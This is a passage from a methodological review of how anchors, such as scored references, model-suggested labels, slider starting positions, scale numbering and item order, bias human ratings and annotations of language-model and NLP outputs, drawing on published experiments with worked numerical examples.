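The averages quoted earlier, 58.92 without the reference and 72.94 with it, come from the workers who answered both questions on one screen. With one question per screen, the averages were 61.25 and 69.02. Under the linear model, the pull weight w is (72.94 − 58.92)/(100 − 58.92) = 0.34 for the shared screen and (69.02 − 61.25)/(100 − 61.25) = 0.20 for separate screens. The pull was stronger for readability than for coherence, with w at about 0.52 and 0.21 when both questions shared a screen. This is surprising if people rely on anchors when they are unsure, because coherence is the more subjective of the two.

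Santhanam and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is close to 1 when almost all the variation in scores comes from differences between the items, and close to 0 when raters' scores have little in common.

| Layout | Quality | ICC without reference | ICC with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | Readability | 0.74 | 0.921 |
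| Both questions on one screen | Coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| One question per screen | Readability | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| One question per screen | Coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 |

With a reference, agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other, for readability on its own screen. The biggest rise was in large part due to low agreement without a reference, at 0.151. Workers without a reference reached 0.76 on the same question when it shared a screen with readability, and a separate screen seems unlikely to have lowered agreement that much. The group that scored 0.151 had only 18 people, so a few erratic workers are a likelier explanation.

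#### How much of the shift is anchoring

The small groups also make the averages less reliable. Santhanam and colleagues compared workers who took less than the average time of 57 minutes with those who took more. The reference hardly affected the faster workers, whose averages rose from 71.19 to 73.53 with two questions per screen and from 61.96 to 64.02 with one. The slower workers' averages rose from 39.65 to 72.35 with two questions and from 58.75 to 83 with one. The paper gives two conflicting sets of subgroup sizes, but only one reproduces the overall averages. In that set, 11 slow workers had no reference and 16 had one, so nearly all of the shift comes from 27 people.

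The scores of the fast and slow workers imply a standard deviation of at least 15 points between workers in the two-question group without a reference. If workers in the other groups varied as much, the 14-point shift is about three standard errors and probably real, while the 8-point shift is about one and a half and could be chance. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that asking one question per screen may reduce anchoring, but the difference between 0.34 and 0.20 is far too uncertain to show this.

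Even if the shift is real, it may not be anchoring. Workers without a reference had no fixed unit, so someone who treats 50 as the top mark might average 30 and be no harsher than someone who marks out of 100 and averages 60. An example worth 100 would give both workers the same unit, raising the average and the agreement without changing anyone's opinion of the chatbots. The average of 39.65 among seven slow workers is what one would expect if some people had picked a smaller unit. A better comparison group would rate on a scale from 0 to 100 with no example. Until someone runs that comparison, 0.34 is best read as the combined effect of an anchor and a shared unit.

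The number and the text also always appeared together, as Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge, so either could have caused the shift. The number, whether as an anchor or as a unit, probably had more effect than the text, because seeing a good reply next to three clumsy ones should make the clumsy ones look worse by contrast, yet their ratings went up.

#### The finding it called into question

Santhanam and colleagues were responding to evidence that scored references improve ratings. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, had crowdworkers rate sentences that three systems had generated from structured data, with 100 sentences per system and three workers per sentence. They compared a six-point scale, magnitude estimation with a scored reference, and their own method, RankME, in which workers also score the systems' outputs relative to each other. These are the ICCs when workers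 rated each quality in a separate task:

| Quality | Six-point scale | Scored reference | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The advantage was less consistent when workers rated all three qualities in one task. Agreement on informativeness was then 0.93 with the six-point scale, 0.59 with the scored reference and 0.72 with RankME.

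Novikova and colleagues credit the continuous scale and the relative ranking for the improvement, while Santhanam and colleagues wonder whether raters were simply anchoring on 100. The RankME experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it introduced the scored reference and the continuous scale together. The chatbot experiment is a cleaner test of the reference, since every worker used a free scale, but its result could equally mean that the reference gave workers a shared unit or that they anchored on it.

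The question may not matter much for a ranking. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), for example, reports a ranking of 20 text-generation systems and a baseline from a competition that used RankME. The question matters more when someone reads a score of 73 as a measure of how good a chatbot is.

### Agreement and accuracy

As in the linear model, a shared anchor pulls raters' scores closer together, but it can also pull them away from the true scores. In this invented example, raters A and B score three outputs, first without a reference and then with one scored 100, using w = 0.4.

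| Deserved score | A alone | B alone | A with reference | B with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 25 | 61 | 55 |
| 50 | 55 | 45 | 73 | 67 |
| 70 | 75 | 65 | 85 | 79 |

Anchoring shrinks the gap between the raters from 10 points to 6, but it moves every score further from what the output deserves, raising the errors from 5 points each to between 9 and 31. In a real study nobody has the deserved scores in the first column, so the anchored scores would look more reliable because they are closer together.

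Unlike a simple count of points, the ICC doesn't change in this example, because a fixed anchor shrinks the differences between outputs by the same 40% as the differences between raters. Santhanam and colleagues took logarithms of the scores first, so the argument applies less exactly to their data, but a plain pull towards 100 still doesn't readily explain the large rises in their table. A shared unit might explain them, and so might the reference replies, which were different for every conversation and could have pushed all the workers' scores up on one item and down on another.

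Suggested scores do that, because each item gets its own anchor. Suppose two outputs both deserve 50. Rater A gives them 55 and 45, and rater B gives them 45 and 55, so they disagree about which is better. Then a model suggests 20 for the first and 80 for the second. With w = 0.4, A's scores become 41 and 59, and B's become 35 and 65. The raters now agree that the second output is better, though the two are equally good, and all four scores are further from 50 than before.

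Hiring more raters doesn't remove the bias from an anchor, because averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share. If an output deserves 70 and individual ratings vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 20, an anchor of 100 with w = 0.4 moves the average to 82 and reduces the standard deviation to 12. For a single rater, the typical error (the root mean square) is 20 without the anchor and √(12² + 12²), or about 17, with it, so the anchored rating is slightly more accurate. For the average of five raters, it is 20/√5, or about 9, without the anchor and √(12² + 12²/5), or about 13, with it. An anchor therefore does the most harm in studies that collect several ratings per item to improve accuracy.

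### Correcting a program's answer

Linguists often build collections of annotated sentences by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this affects the annotations. Their annotators were five students with a background in linguistics who had trained for two months and then done annotation work for another five. The test used 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each word, the annotators gave the part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of dependency.

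For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch and a second corrected that student's work. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections didn't know where the annotation came from. This produced three answer keys, and Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each one. The table shows the percentage of words for which the parser got both the dependency and its type right.

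| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tie on the human key, but each beats the other by 3.5 to 4.3 points on the key made from its own output. A developer with only the Turbo key would have reported that Turbo was clearly better. Both parsers also score higher on each other's keys than on the human one, so using suggestions from a different program reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

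The parsers' higher scores could be fair if the corrected output were a better answer key. To check this, the fifth student judged the places where the keys differed, without knowing which key was which. When the keys disagreed about which word another word depends on, the judgments favored the human key over the Turbo key in 64% of 444 cases, and over the RBG key in 61% of 435. The human key was better overall, but the judgments favored the corrected parser output in more than a third of these cases, so some of the parsers' gains were probably deserved.

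The comparison is also uneven. Two students worked on each sentence in the human key, but only one worked on each sentence in the parser keys, so the additional review may explain part of the difference in quality. A 1993 study by Marcus and colleagues, which had no such review, reached the opposite conclusion about quality. According to Berzak and colleagues, it found that agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output, and that the corrected annotations were also better. Overall, expert annotators carry over some of a parser's mistakes, and two people working without a parser can do better than one person working with it. It is less clear whether one person does better with or without the parser.

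The mistakes were concentrated where the two parsers disagreed. When a student had approved an annotation that differed from the human key and came from only one parser, the judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had produced the annotation, they preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, showing people the annotations on which several parsers agree and having them do the rest from scratch. Someone collecting ratings could do the same with suggested scores from two or three language models, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so raters could be shown wrong scores that the models agree on.

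### Labels from a language model

Anchoring on suggested labels can be much stronger when the task is subjective and the annotators are not experts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust or not wanting to catch the virus. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or as choices already highlighted in the form.

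Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given the same quotes. With the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions therefore changed the majority's decision on roughly 70% to 80% of the labels it would otherwise have left out. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted in the form.

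GPT-4 then looked far better at the task. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds all the right labels and no wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The score for Llama 3.1, which supplied suggestions to a separate group, rose similarly from 0.44 to 0.79. A majority of unaided workers applied the label for basing decisions on data to 4 quotes, compared with 19 for workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions. The two sets of labels could lead a health department to quite different conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

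These results don't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task has no agreed right answers, unaided workers agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and the suggestions may have taught workers how to use the labels. Workers who saw suggestions said they understood the task better, though they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others. The experiment does show that the labels became mostly GPT-4's, which makes them unsuitable for evaluating GPT-4.

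#### Which errors people catch

A task with right answers shows more about how people miss errors in suggested answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and put errors in some of them. People caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors that they could recognize only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

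Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard the definitions were rather than any anchoring. People also rejected correct suggestions they didn't understand. In one table, the suggested value was right for a technical reason, and only 21% accepted it. Whatever the cause, people checking outputs will remove the obvious slips but miss many of the errors that take thought to spot, which a capable language model is more likely to make.

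Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. This had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, so a few early mistakes do not seem to make people more wary. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either, though it was only £0.75.

Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning that effort discourages checking. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy, so the warning seems overstated if accuracy matters more than the number of corrections.

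Participants' attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation, and those with more favourable views missed more errors. Annotators who enjoy working with AI may therefore be a poor choice for checking its output. This is only a correlation, because attitudes can't be assigned at random.

#### Checking the checkers

If people accept most suggestions, the human step may add little. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites a search evaluation experiment in which human judges edited a model's relevance labels for documents. The researchers saw no obvious benefit over using the model's labels alone. The labels may already have been good, so this result is only weak evidence that the judges checked them carelessly.

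*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls uncritical approval the rubber-stamp effect, and recommends planting wrong labels among the suggestions to see how many the annotators flag. The results on greenhouse gas figures suggest that this share depends heavily on which errors are planted. An evaluator who plants garbled numbers might conclude that annotators catch four errors in five, even though the same annotators miss two thirds of the subtle ones.

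### When to reveal the suggestion

Asking raters for their score before showing them a suggestion is one way to keep them from anchoring on it. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in support of this. According to the essay, people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

However, the essay argues that scoring first has drawbacks, because people find it hard to sum up a long answer in one number without help and change their criteria as they go along. It favors having experts list the information that a good answer should contain, then having a model look for it in the outputs. The experts never see a score from the model, so they can't anchor on one. But this method suits questions of fact better than questions of tone or style, and someone still has to check that the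 model matches the facts correctly.

#### Reading before seeing the anchor

A variant that takes less effort is to let raters read the output first, then show them the suggestion just before they score it. Two experiments in *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) bear on this only indirectly, because participants estimated quantities instead of rating anything. They used background information to estimate eight quantities, including the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. One group saw a number that was clearly too high or too low before the background information, and the other saw it afterwards.

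In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, with 289 people, anchoring was weaker when the anchor came second. They divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so smaller numbers mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the anchor second. If people's unanchored estimates would have been right on average, which is a generous assumption, the anchor pulled estimates an average of 49% of the way from the true value to the anchor when it came first, and 32% when it came second. Reading before seeing the anchor would then remove about a third of the pull.

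The effect size that Wu and colleagues report doesn't match their other statistics. They report d = 0.52 and count it as a success that this lies within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted. But their averages and standard deviations give a d of about 0.79, and their t value of 6.42 gives about 0.76, both above the predicted range. The direction of the effect is clear from all of these figures, but its size and the confirmation of the theory are in doubt. The preregistrations are available only on request, which makes it harder to check what the researchers planned.

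In the second experiment, 175 people did a similar task while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. The order mattered more with six digits and less for people who did well on a separate memory test. If this carries over to ratings, showing the suggestion late would help most with long outputs and tired raters. It might not carry over, because people who estimate the length of a river have little to go on besides the background text and the anchor, whereas a rater who has read an answer may already have an opinion of it. People in both experiments saw the anchor before they committed to an estimate, so neither experiment tests the design in which raters score first.

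#### Anchoring on one's own score

Raters who score first could anchor on their own score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, looked for this in a randomized trial with 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students. Each reviewed the same invented paper. The control group saw its main result as an animated graph that ended in a large improvement. The other group saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was tiny, and submitted their scores. The experimenter then pretended that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the working version and invited them to revise their reviews.

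Reviewers who anchored on their first scores should have ended up below the control group. Here are the average scores:

| Score | First score | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Neither revised score differed significantly from the control group's, and Liu and colleagues reported no evidence of anchoring. With the first score as the anchor and the control group's average as the unanchored rating, w is 0.25 for the overall score and −0.08 for the evidence score.

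The trial could easily have missed even complete anchoring in the overall score. That score varied so much between reviewers that the standard error of the difference between the two groups was about 0.3 points, and the gap would have been only 0.52 points if nobody had revised their score. The evidence score is more informative, because the frozen graph clearly lowered it and the average gap closed completely after revision. Reviewers who were unsure of themselves did finish with lower overall scores than their counterparts in the control group (5.62 against 6.15), but there were only 13 of them in each group.

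The trial also shows why a low rate of revision is poor evidence of anchoring. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen graph, 39 kept their overall score, but the control group's average was only half a point higher, so most of these reviewers had little reason to change their scores.

These reviewers learned a fact that clearly changed the paper, and they could blame a technical fault for their first score. A rater who sees a model's score learns only that it differs from their own, so raters may well hold on to their first scores more firmly than the reviewers did. This matters less because the reason for asking first is to protect the rater's independent opinion. The evaluator should keep both scores, since the first is free of the suggestion's influence and the second is useful for finding things the rater missed.

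### What each design costs

Suggestions and scored references do not reliably save time. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided workers took an average of 54.3 seconds per quote, and workers with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers in the chatbot experiment took 8% longer with a scored reference when each question had its own screen and 20% longer when the questions shared a screen. In expert annotation, however, researchers have long used automatic suggestions because working from them is much faster than starting from scratch.

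| Design | What the evaluator pays for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scored reference | Writing the references, and some additional reading time | Scores are comparable only within the same set-up |
| Suggestion first, then correction | One check per item, which may be quick for experts | Results drift towards the model that made the suggestions |
| Suggestions only where models agree | Running several models, and full human work on the other items | Raters may approve mistakes that the models share |
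| Reading first, suggestion before the score | Almost nothing beyond the correction design | Probably reduces anchoring without removing it |
| Score first, then reveal | A full independent rating and a second look | Slowest, and raters get no help with their first score |
| Independent score only | A full independent rating | Nothing prompts raters to notice what they missed |

An evaluator can reduce the time raters spend on second looks by revealing the suggestion only when it is far from the rater's score, say by more than 20 points. This introduces a bias, because the evaluator then asks for a revision only when the rater and the model disagree. Most revisions will bring the two closer together, and a rating that is wrong in the same way as the model's never gets a second look. Sending back a random sample of the agreeing cases as well would show how often the rater and the model make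 the same error, and would stop raters from treating every request for a revision as a sign that they had made a mistake.

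## Choosing the rating scale and where it starts

The rating scale can also act as an anchor, even when raters see no reference or suggested score. A slider's handle has a starting position, raters read one end of any scale before the other, and the numbers at the two ends affect what raters take the lowest and highest scores to mean. Survey researchers have tested each of these features separately, mostly with questions about people's attitudes and habits rather than model outputs.

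### Where the handle sits

*Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments, with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents, that varied where the slider handle started. On sliders with 101 points, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On sliders with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no significant or consistent effect.

This makes sense if people stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. Someone whose opinion is around 50 has little reason to drag a handle from 50 to 53, whereas neighbouring options on a seven-point scale mean clearly different things. Many of the extra 50s may therefore be close to what the rater thinks. The harmful ones come from people who would have answered, say, 80 but didn't bother to move the handle, and a spike at 50 doesn't show how many there are.

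*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) reports two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents. The slider handle's starting position affected answers, and people on smartphones were more sensitive to it. Maineri et al. call their results on anchoring inconclusive. This is compatible with the effect on answers, because a preset answer can change what people report without changing their opinion.

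*Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019) lists three reasons why people keep a preset answer: it takes less effort, it looks like a recommendation, and people tend to prefer things as they are. The researchers surveyed 864 Americans, half of whom found an answer already in the box and had to drag it out to change it. People chose an option about 8 percentage points more often when it was preset. For questions about emotions, the researchers chose presets that went against the usual answers to make the effect as large as possible, so 8 points is probably on the high side.

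Some participants in that survey also received payments designed to reward honest answers, and the effect among them was about 5 points. The payments helped with quick questions about the previous day's emotions, apparently because people put in more effort, but not with harder questions about health. Rating a long model output is more like answering the harder questions, so a bonus may do little to stop raters from accepting a preset score.

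#### Untouched sliders as missing answers

If the software treats an untouched slider as unanswered, the default produces missing answers instead of a cluster of ratings at the starting position. In *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015) had 3,598 people answer 22 questions about car insurance using either buttons or sliders. The handle started at the left, in the middle, at the right or outside the scale. The instructions told people to click the handle if they agreed with its position, but many evidently didn't. When the handle started at the right end of a five-point scale, people left about 8 of the 22 questions unanswered on average.

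The missing answers also distorted the remaining ones. When the handle started in the middle of the five-point scale, people who answered chose the middle option about 85% less often than the other groups. Compared with people who used buttons, they chose 4 or 5 about 30% more often, while people whose handle started on the right did so about 15% less often. A company that reported only the share of high scores would therefore have overstated or understated customer satisfaction, relative to buttons, depending on where the handle started.

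### If 10% of raters leave the slider at 50

Suppose system A deserves an average of 80 and system B deserves 60. The slider opens at 50, and the software records 50 if a rater doesn't move it. If 10% of raters click "next" without touching it, A's average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77, and B's is 59. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. A pull weight of 0.1 toward 50 on every rater would produce the same averages, but here 90% of raters were unaffected and the rest gave no opinion.

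Untouched sliders also change the spread of the scores. If the other raters' scores have a standard deviation of 15 for each system, adding the 50s raises it to about 16.8 for A and lowers it to about 14.5 for B. Because of these changes and the smaller gap, the evaluator needs about 36% more ratings to detect the difference as reliably. If someone changes the default from 50 to 100 partway through the project, every average rises by 5 points even if the models stay the same.

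Deleting all the 50s can introduce an error, because some raters may have meant 50. If the 10% who left A's slider at 50 had read the answers and thought they deserved 50, the correct average would be 77, and deleting those ratings would raise it to 80. The evaluator can't tell from the scores whether those raters meant 50 or just didn't move the slider. A log of which raters touched the handle would identify the doubtful ratings, but it wouldn't show which of those raters agreed with the default. The evaluator can avoid this problem only by making raters confirm their rating.

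### Dragging and clicking

Raters who move the handle may still stop too close to where it started. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2026) compared sliders with buttons in six studies with more than 22,000 participants. People who dragged a slider gave answers closer to the start of the scale than people who clicked a button.

Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* gives an example from the first study, in which everyone had to begin from the same point on the scale. When asked how well "I am bossy" described them, from 1 (not at all) to 8 (fully), people using sliders averaged 3.77 and people using buttons averaged 4.02. With 1 as the anchor and the button average as the unanchored rating, w is 0.25/3.02, or about 0.08. If the same pull applied to a slider that started at 0 and ran to 100,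 an answer that deserved 60 would get about 55. This estimate is rough because it comes from one question on a much shorter scale.

Brucks and Levav's explanation is that a person who drags a handle pays attention to each option it passes, and is more likely to choose an option they have noticed. Several results support this:

- When the slider started on the right, answers shifted to the right.
- The effect also appeared with options that had no natural order, so it doesn't depend on a sense of larger and smaller numbers.
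- Eye tracking showed that slider users looked more at the options near the start.
- Slider users began moving the handle earlier than button users clicked, but took about as long to finish.

The pull disappears when people click their chosen position on the slider instead of dragging the handle there. An evaluator who wants a continuous scale can therefore keep the slider and have raters click on it.

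Some participants quickly swiped the handle to the far end, which Brucks and Levav call whipping. They found that these people knew from the start that they wanted the extreme answer. If raters do the same, a slider that starts at 0 could lower the scores of good outputs but leave excellent ones at 100. That would exaggerate the gap between them, whereas a constant w would shrink it.

### A suggested position without numbers

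*Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) reports the experiment closest to rating a product. The 246 participants rated quality on a slider with no numbers. A marked section showed the range in which the true quality lay, and participants earned more the closer their rating was to the true quality. Every value in the range was equally likely, so the best answer was the middle.

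Some participants saw a suggested rating at the top or bottom of the slider, some saw the average of their group's ratings from the previous round, and some saw no suggestion. Participants could accept a suggestion or replace it by clicking elsewhere on the slider. They didn't have to drag the handle away from the suggested rating, so dragging can't explain the results.

The high suggestion raised ratings by about 3.4% of the width of the marked section compared with no suggestion, but the low suggestion did not lower them. Ratings moved about 8% of the way towards the group's average (a w of about 0.08), but this effect came from averages above the best answer. These figures exclude people who accepted a suggestion outright, though Oezcelik and Tolksdorf report that including them doesn't change the conclusions.

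The effects are small, but the participants could see the range that contained the right answer. A rater judging the quality of an explanation has no such guide and may rely more on a suggested position. Because high and low suggestions had different effects, an evaluator also can't assume that high and low starting points will cancel out.

### Which end raters read first

A button scale has no handle with a starting position, but raters still read the options in some order. Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, tested the effect of this order in a Dutch panel, with 3,007 people in September 2014 and 2,740 a month later. The 15 questions were about mindfulness and politics, with the options listed down the screen. The list began with the low or negative end for half of the respondents and with the high or positive end for the other half.

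Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, answers averaged 0.567 when the high end came first and 0.551 when the low end did. In the first survey, this difference appeared on seven-point scales but not on five-point ones, as in two earlier experiments that Yan and colleagues cite. In the second survey, the number of scale points did not clearly affect it.

The direction of the scale did not affect how consistently people answered from one month to the next. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.56 with the low end first and 0.57 with the high end first. But in a statistical model, direction accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers about mindfulness and 3% for politics. Direction may therefore affect some people much more than the small average difference suggests.

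Yan and colleagues recommend keeping the same scale direction throughout a study. For model ratings, a 1.6-point difference matters mainly when a team compares scores from forms that run in opposite directions.

### The numbers on the scale

The numbers at the ends of a scale can affect ratings more than the reading order does. In a survey reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent values, −5 to 0, when it ran from −5 to 5. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first and 7.3 for the second.

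Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people take 0 to mean an absence of success, but −5 to mean outright failure. Students in a second experiment showed a similar shift when they rated their parents, so reluctance to call oneself a failure doesn't fully explain the result. In a third experiment, the scale also changed how 22 students interpreted someone else's ratings. They guessed that a person who rated their satisfaction with their health at −4 on the scale from −5 to 5 had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 times for the equivalent rating of 1 on the scale from 0 to 10.

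Negative numbers on a scale can also lower ratings. In *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025), 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Average ratings on all five questions were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower when the scale ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. On the question about people in the world, 82% chose a value below the middle of the −5 to 5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale.

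In both experiments, fewer people chose the middle of the scale when it was marked 0 instead of 5. In the German survey, the share fell from 20% to 9%. Perhaps the two results look contradictory because a plus or minus sign makes people commit to the side they already lean towards, which was the higher end for their own success and the lower end for climate change. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite one experiment that may not fit this explanation. It asked how entertaining television adverts were compared with the programmes, and negative numbers raised the ratings, which fits only if most people leaned towards the adverts.

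If this explanation is right, a scale from −5 to 5 would raise the scores of a mostly good chatbot and lower those of a mostly bad one. But it is better to choose a scale based on what the lowest score should mean. Schwarz and colleagues advise using negative numbers when a quality has an opposite, and starting at zero when the lowest possible level is the quality's absence. An answer about stale bread can't have less than no detail, so a scale from 0 to 10 suits detail. But the answer can be unhelpful either because it contains nothing useful or because it misleads, so a helpfulness scale should make clear which of these the lowest score covers.

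Marks along the scale also affect ratings. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, ran an online experiment with 2,000 people and 250,000 trials. In one task, people rated the blackness of 50 shades of grey that were evenly spaced to the eye. Tick marks and labels along the slider considerably biased the distribution of answers. In the Trento surveys, showing people the number for their position led to more rounded scores, so raters using a 101-point slider may use far fewer than 101 values.

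### What current interfaces show raters

Designers of preference datasets and of translation evaluations have made opposite choices about showing raters numbers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, to avoid anchoring and to keep the scores in one conversation from influencing those in the next. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 of the same people rated whole conversations on a scale from 0 to 100 with the same labels at the ends. They also ranked the models, which gives a check on the ratings that doesn't depend on how people use a slider.

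Translation raters, in contrast, are often told what particular numbers mean. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), as in the WMT evaluations, they score a translation after marking its errors. The guidelines in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) define 0% as no meaning preserved, 66% as most meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes, and 100% as perfect. The annotation tool's instructions in *Pearmut* (2026) also define 100% as perfect. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the single score with a more structured form, in which raters also choose error categories from menus and add comments.

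Both choices are reasonable. Defined levels give raters a common unit, which the workers in the chatbot experiment lacked unless they saw the scored reference. But raters may also favor scores at those levels, giving 66 to a translation that should get 72. Hiding the numbers should reduce rounding and make it harder for raters to remember and repeat an earlier score, but raters may differ on which point of the scale means "nearly perfect". It also doesn't remove the influence of the handle's starting position, because raters can see that the handle started in the middle without knowing that the middle is 50.

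### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the main ways of limiting these effects is uneven, and none of it comes from people rating model outputs.

| Design | What experiments have found | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Less pull towards the start than with dragging | Raters of model outputs will benefit as much as survey respondents |
| Handle appears on the first click | Few missing answers with 7 or 21 points, more with 101 | Requiring a click will fill the gaps with real opinions |
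| Handle starts outside the scale | Results close to those of buttons on five-point scales, less so on 11-point ones | Raters will drag it past the low options and stop early |
| Required first move | Answers still lean towards the starting side | Raters will think more carefully once they have to move it |
| Random starting position | No direct test in these studies | No system will gain an advantage from the handle |

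Buttons are the safest choice for short scales. Sliders carry risks and have few advantages, although the research firm MeasuringU found no substantial difference in average scores between the two. In the car insurance survey, 76% of people who had mainly used buttons said they preferred them, while 63% of those who had mainly used sliders preferred sliders.

If an evaluator needs a finer scale, a line with no handle until the rater clicks on it avoids a default answer and the need to drag. Missing answers are a drawback of 101-point scales, but they are easier to deal with than false answers of 50 because the software can ask the rater to go back. A 21-point scale may be a good compromise, since it had few missing answers and no consistent default effect.

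Requiring raters to move the handle before their answer counts shows that they have answered, but the starting point still influences their answer. Buskirk describes an experiment by Sellers that had this requirement. People whose handle started at the right still chose more answers on the right, and those whose handle started at the left chose more low answers.

Starting the handle at a random position spreads the pull evenly between systems but doesn't cancel it. If the position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, its average is 50. With w = 0.08, systems that deserve 80 and 60 would average 77.6 and 59.2, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 18.4. The random start would also add a little noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points per rating. If high starting points pull harder than low ones, as they did in Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's experiment, the scores would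 also be too high overall. A random start is therefore most useful to an evaluator who has to keep a draggable slider. The software should save the starting position with each rating so that the evaluator can later estimate how far it moved the scores.

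## Ordering the items in a rating session

A rater's score for an output also depends on what the rater has already seen in the session. The item just before it can raise or lower the score. The first few items set the rater's standard for good and bad outputs. Scores can also drift slowly as the rater gets tired, bored or more skilled.

Suppose the answer about stale bread deserves 60. It might get 61 right after an excellent answer, 55 in a session that opened with twenty excellent answers, and 62 at the end of a long afternoon. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found shifts of each kind. Evaluators need to know which kind they face, because shuffling the items keeps an output from being consistently helped or hurt by the item before it, but doesn't keep the rater from getting tired.

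### The previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed scores that crowdworkers had given to Spanish–English machine translations. Workers scored batches of 100 items on a slider from 0 to 100. At least 15 workers scored each batch, and all of them saw it in the same order. To put strict and lenient workers on a common scale, the researchers converted each score to standard deviations from that worker's own average. They then fitted this equation:

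current score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality + noise

Quality is the average score from at least 15 good workers. If workers judge each translation on its own, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast. β₁ corresponds to the pull weight w in the linear model of anchoring, with the previous score as the anchor.

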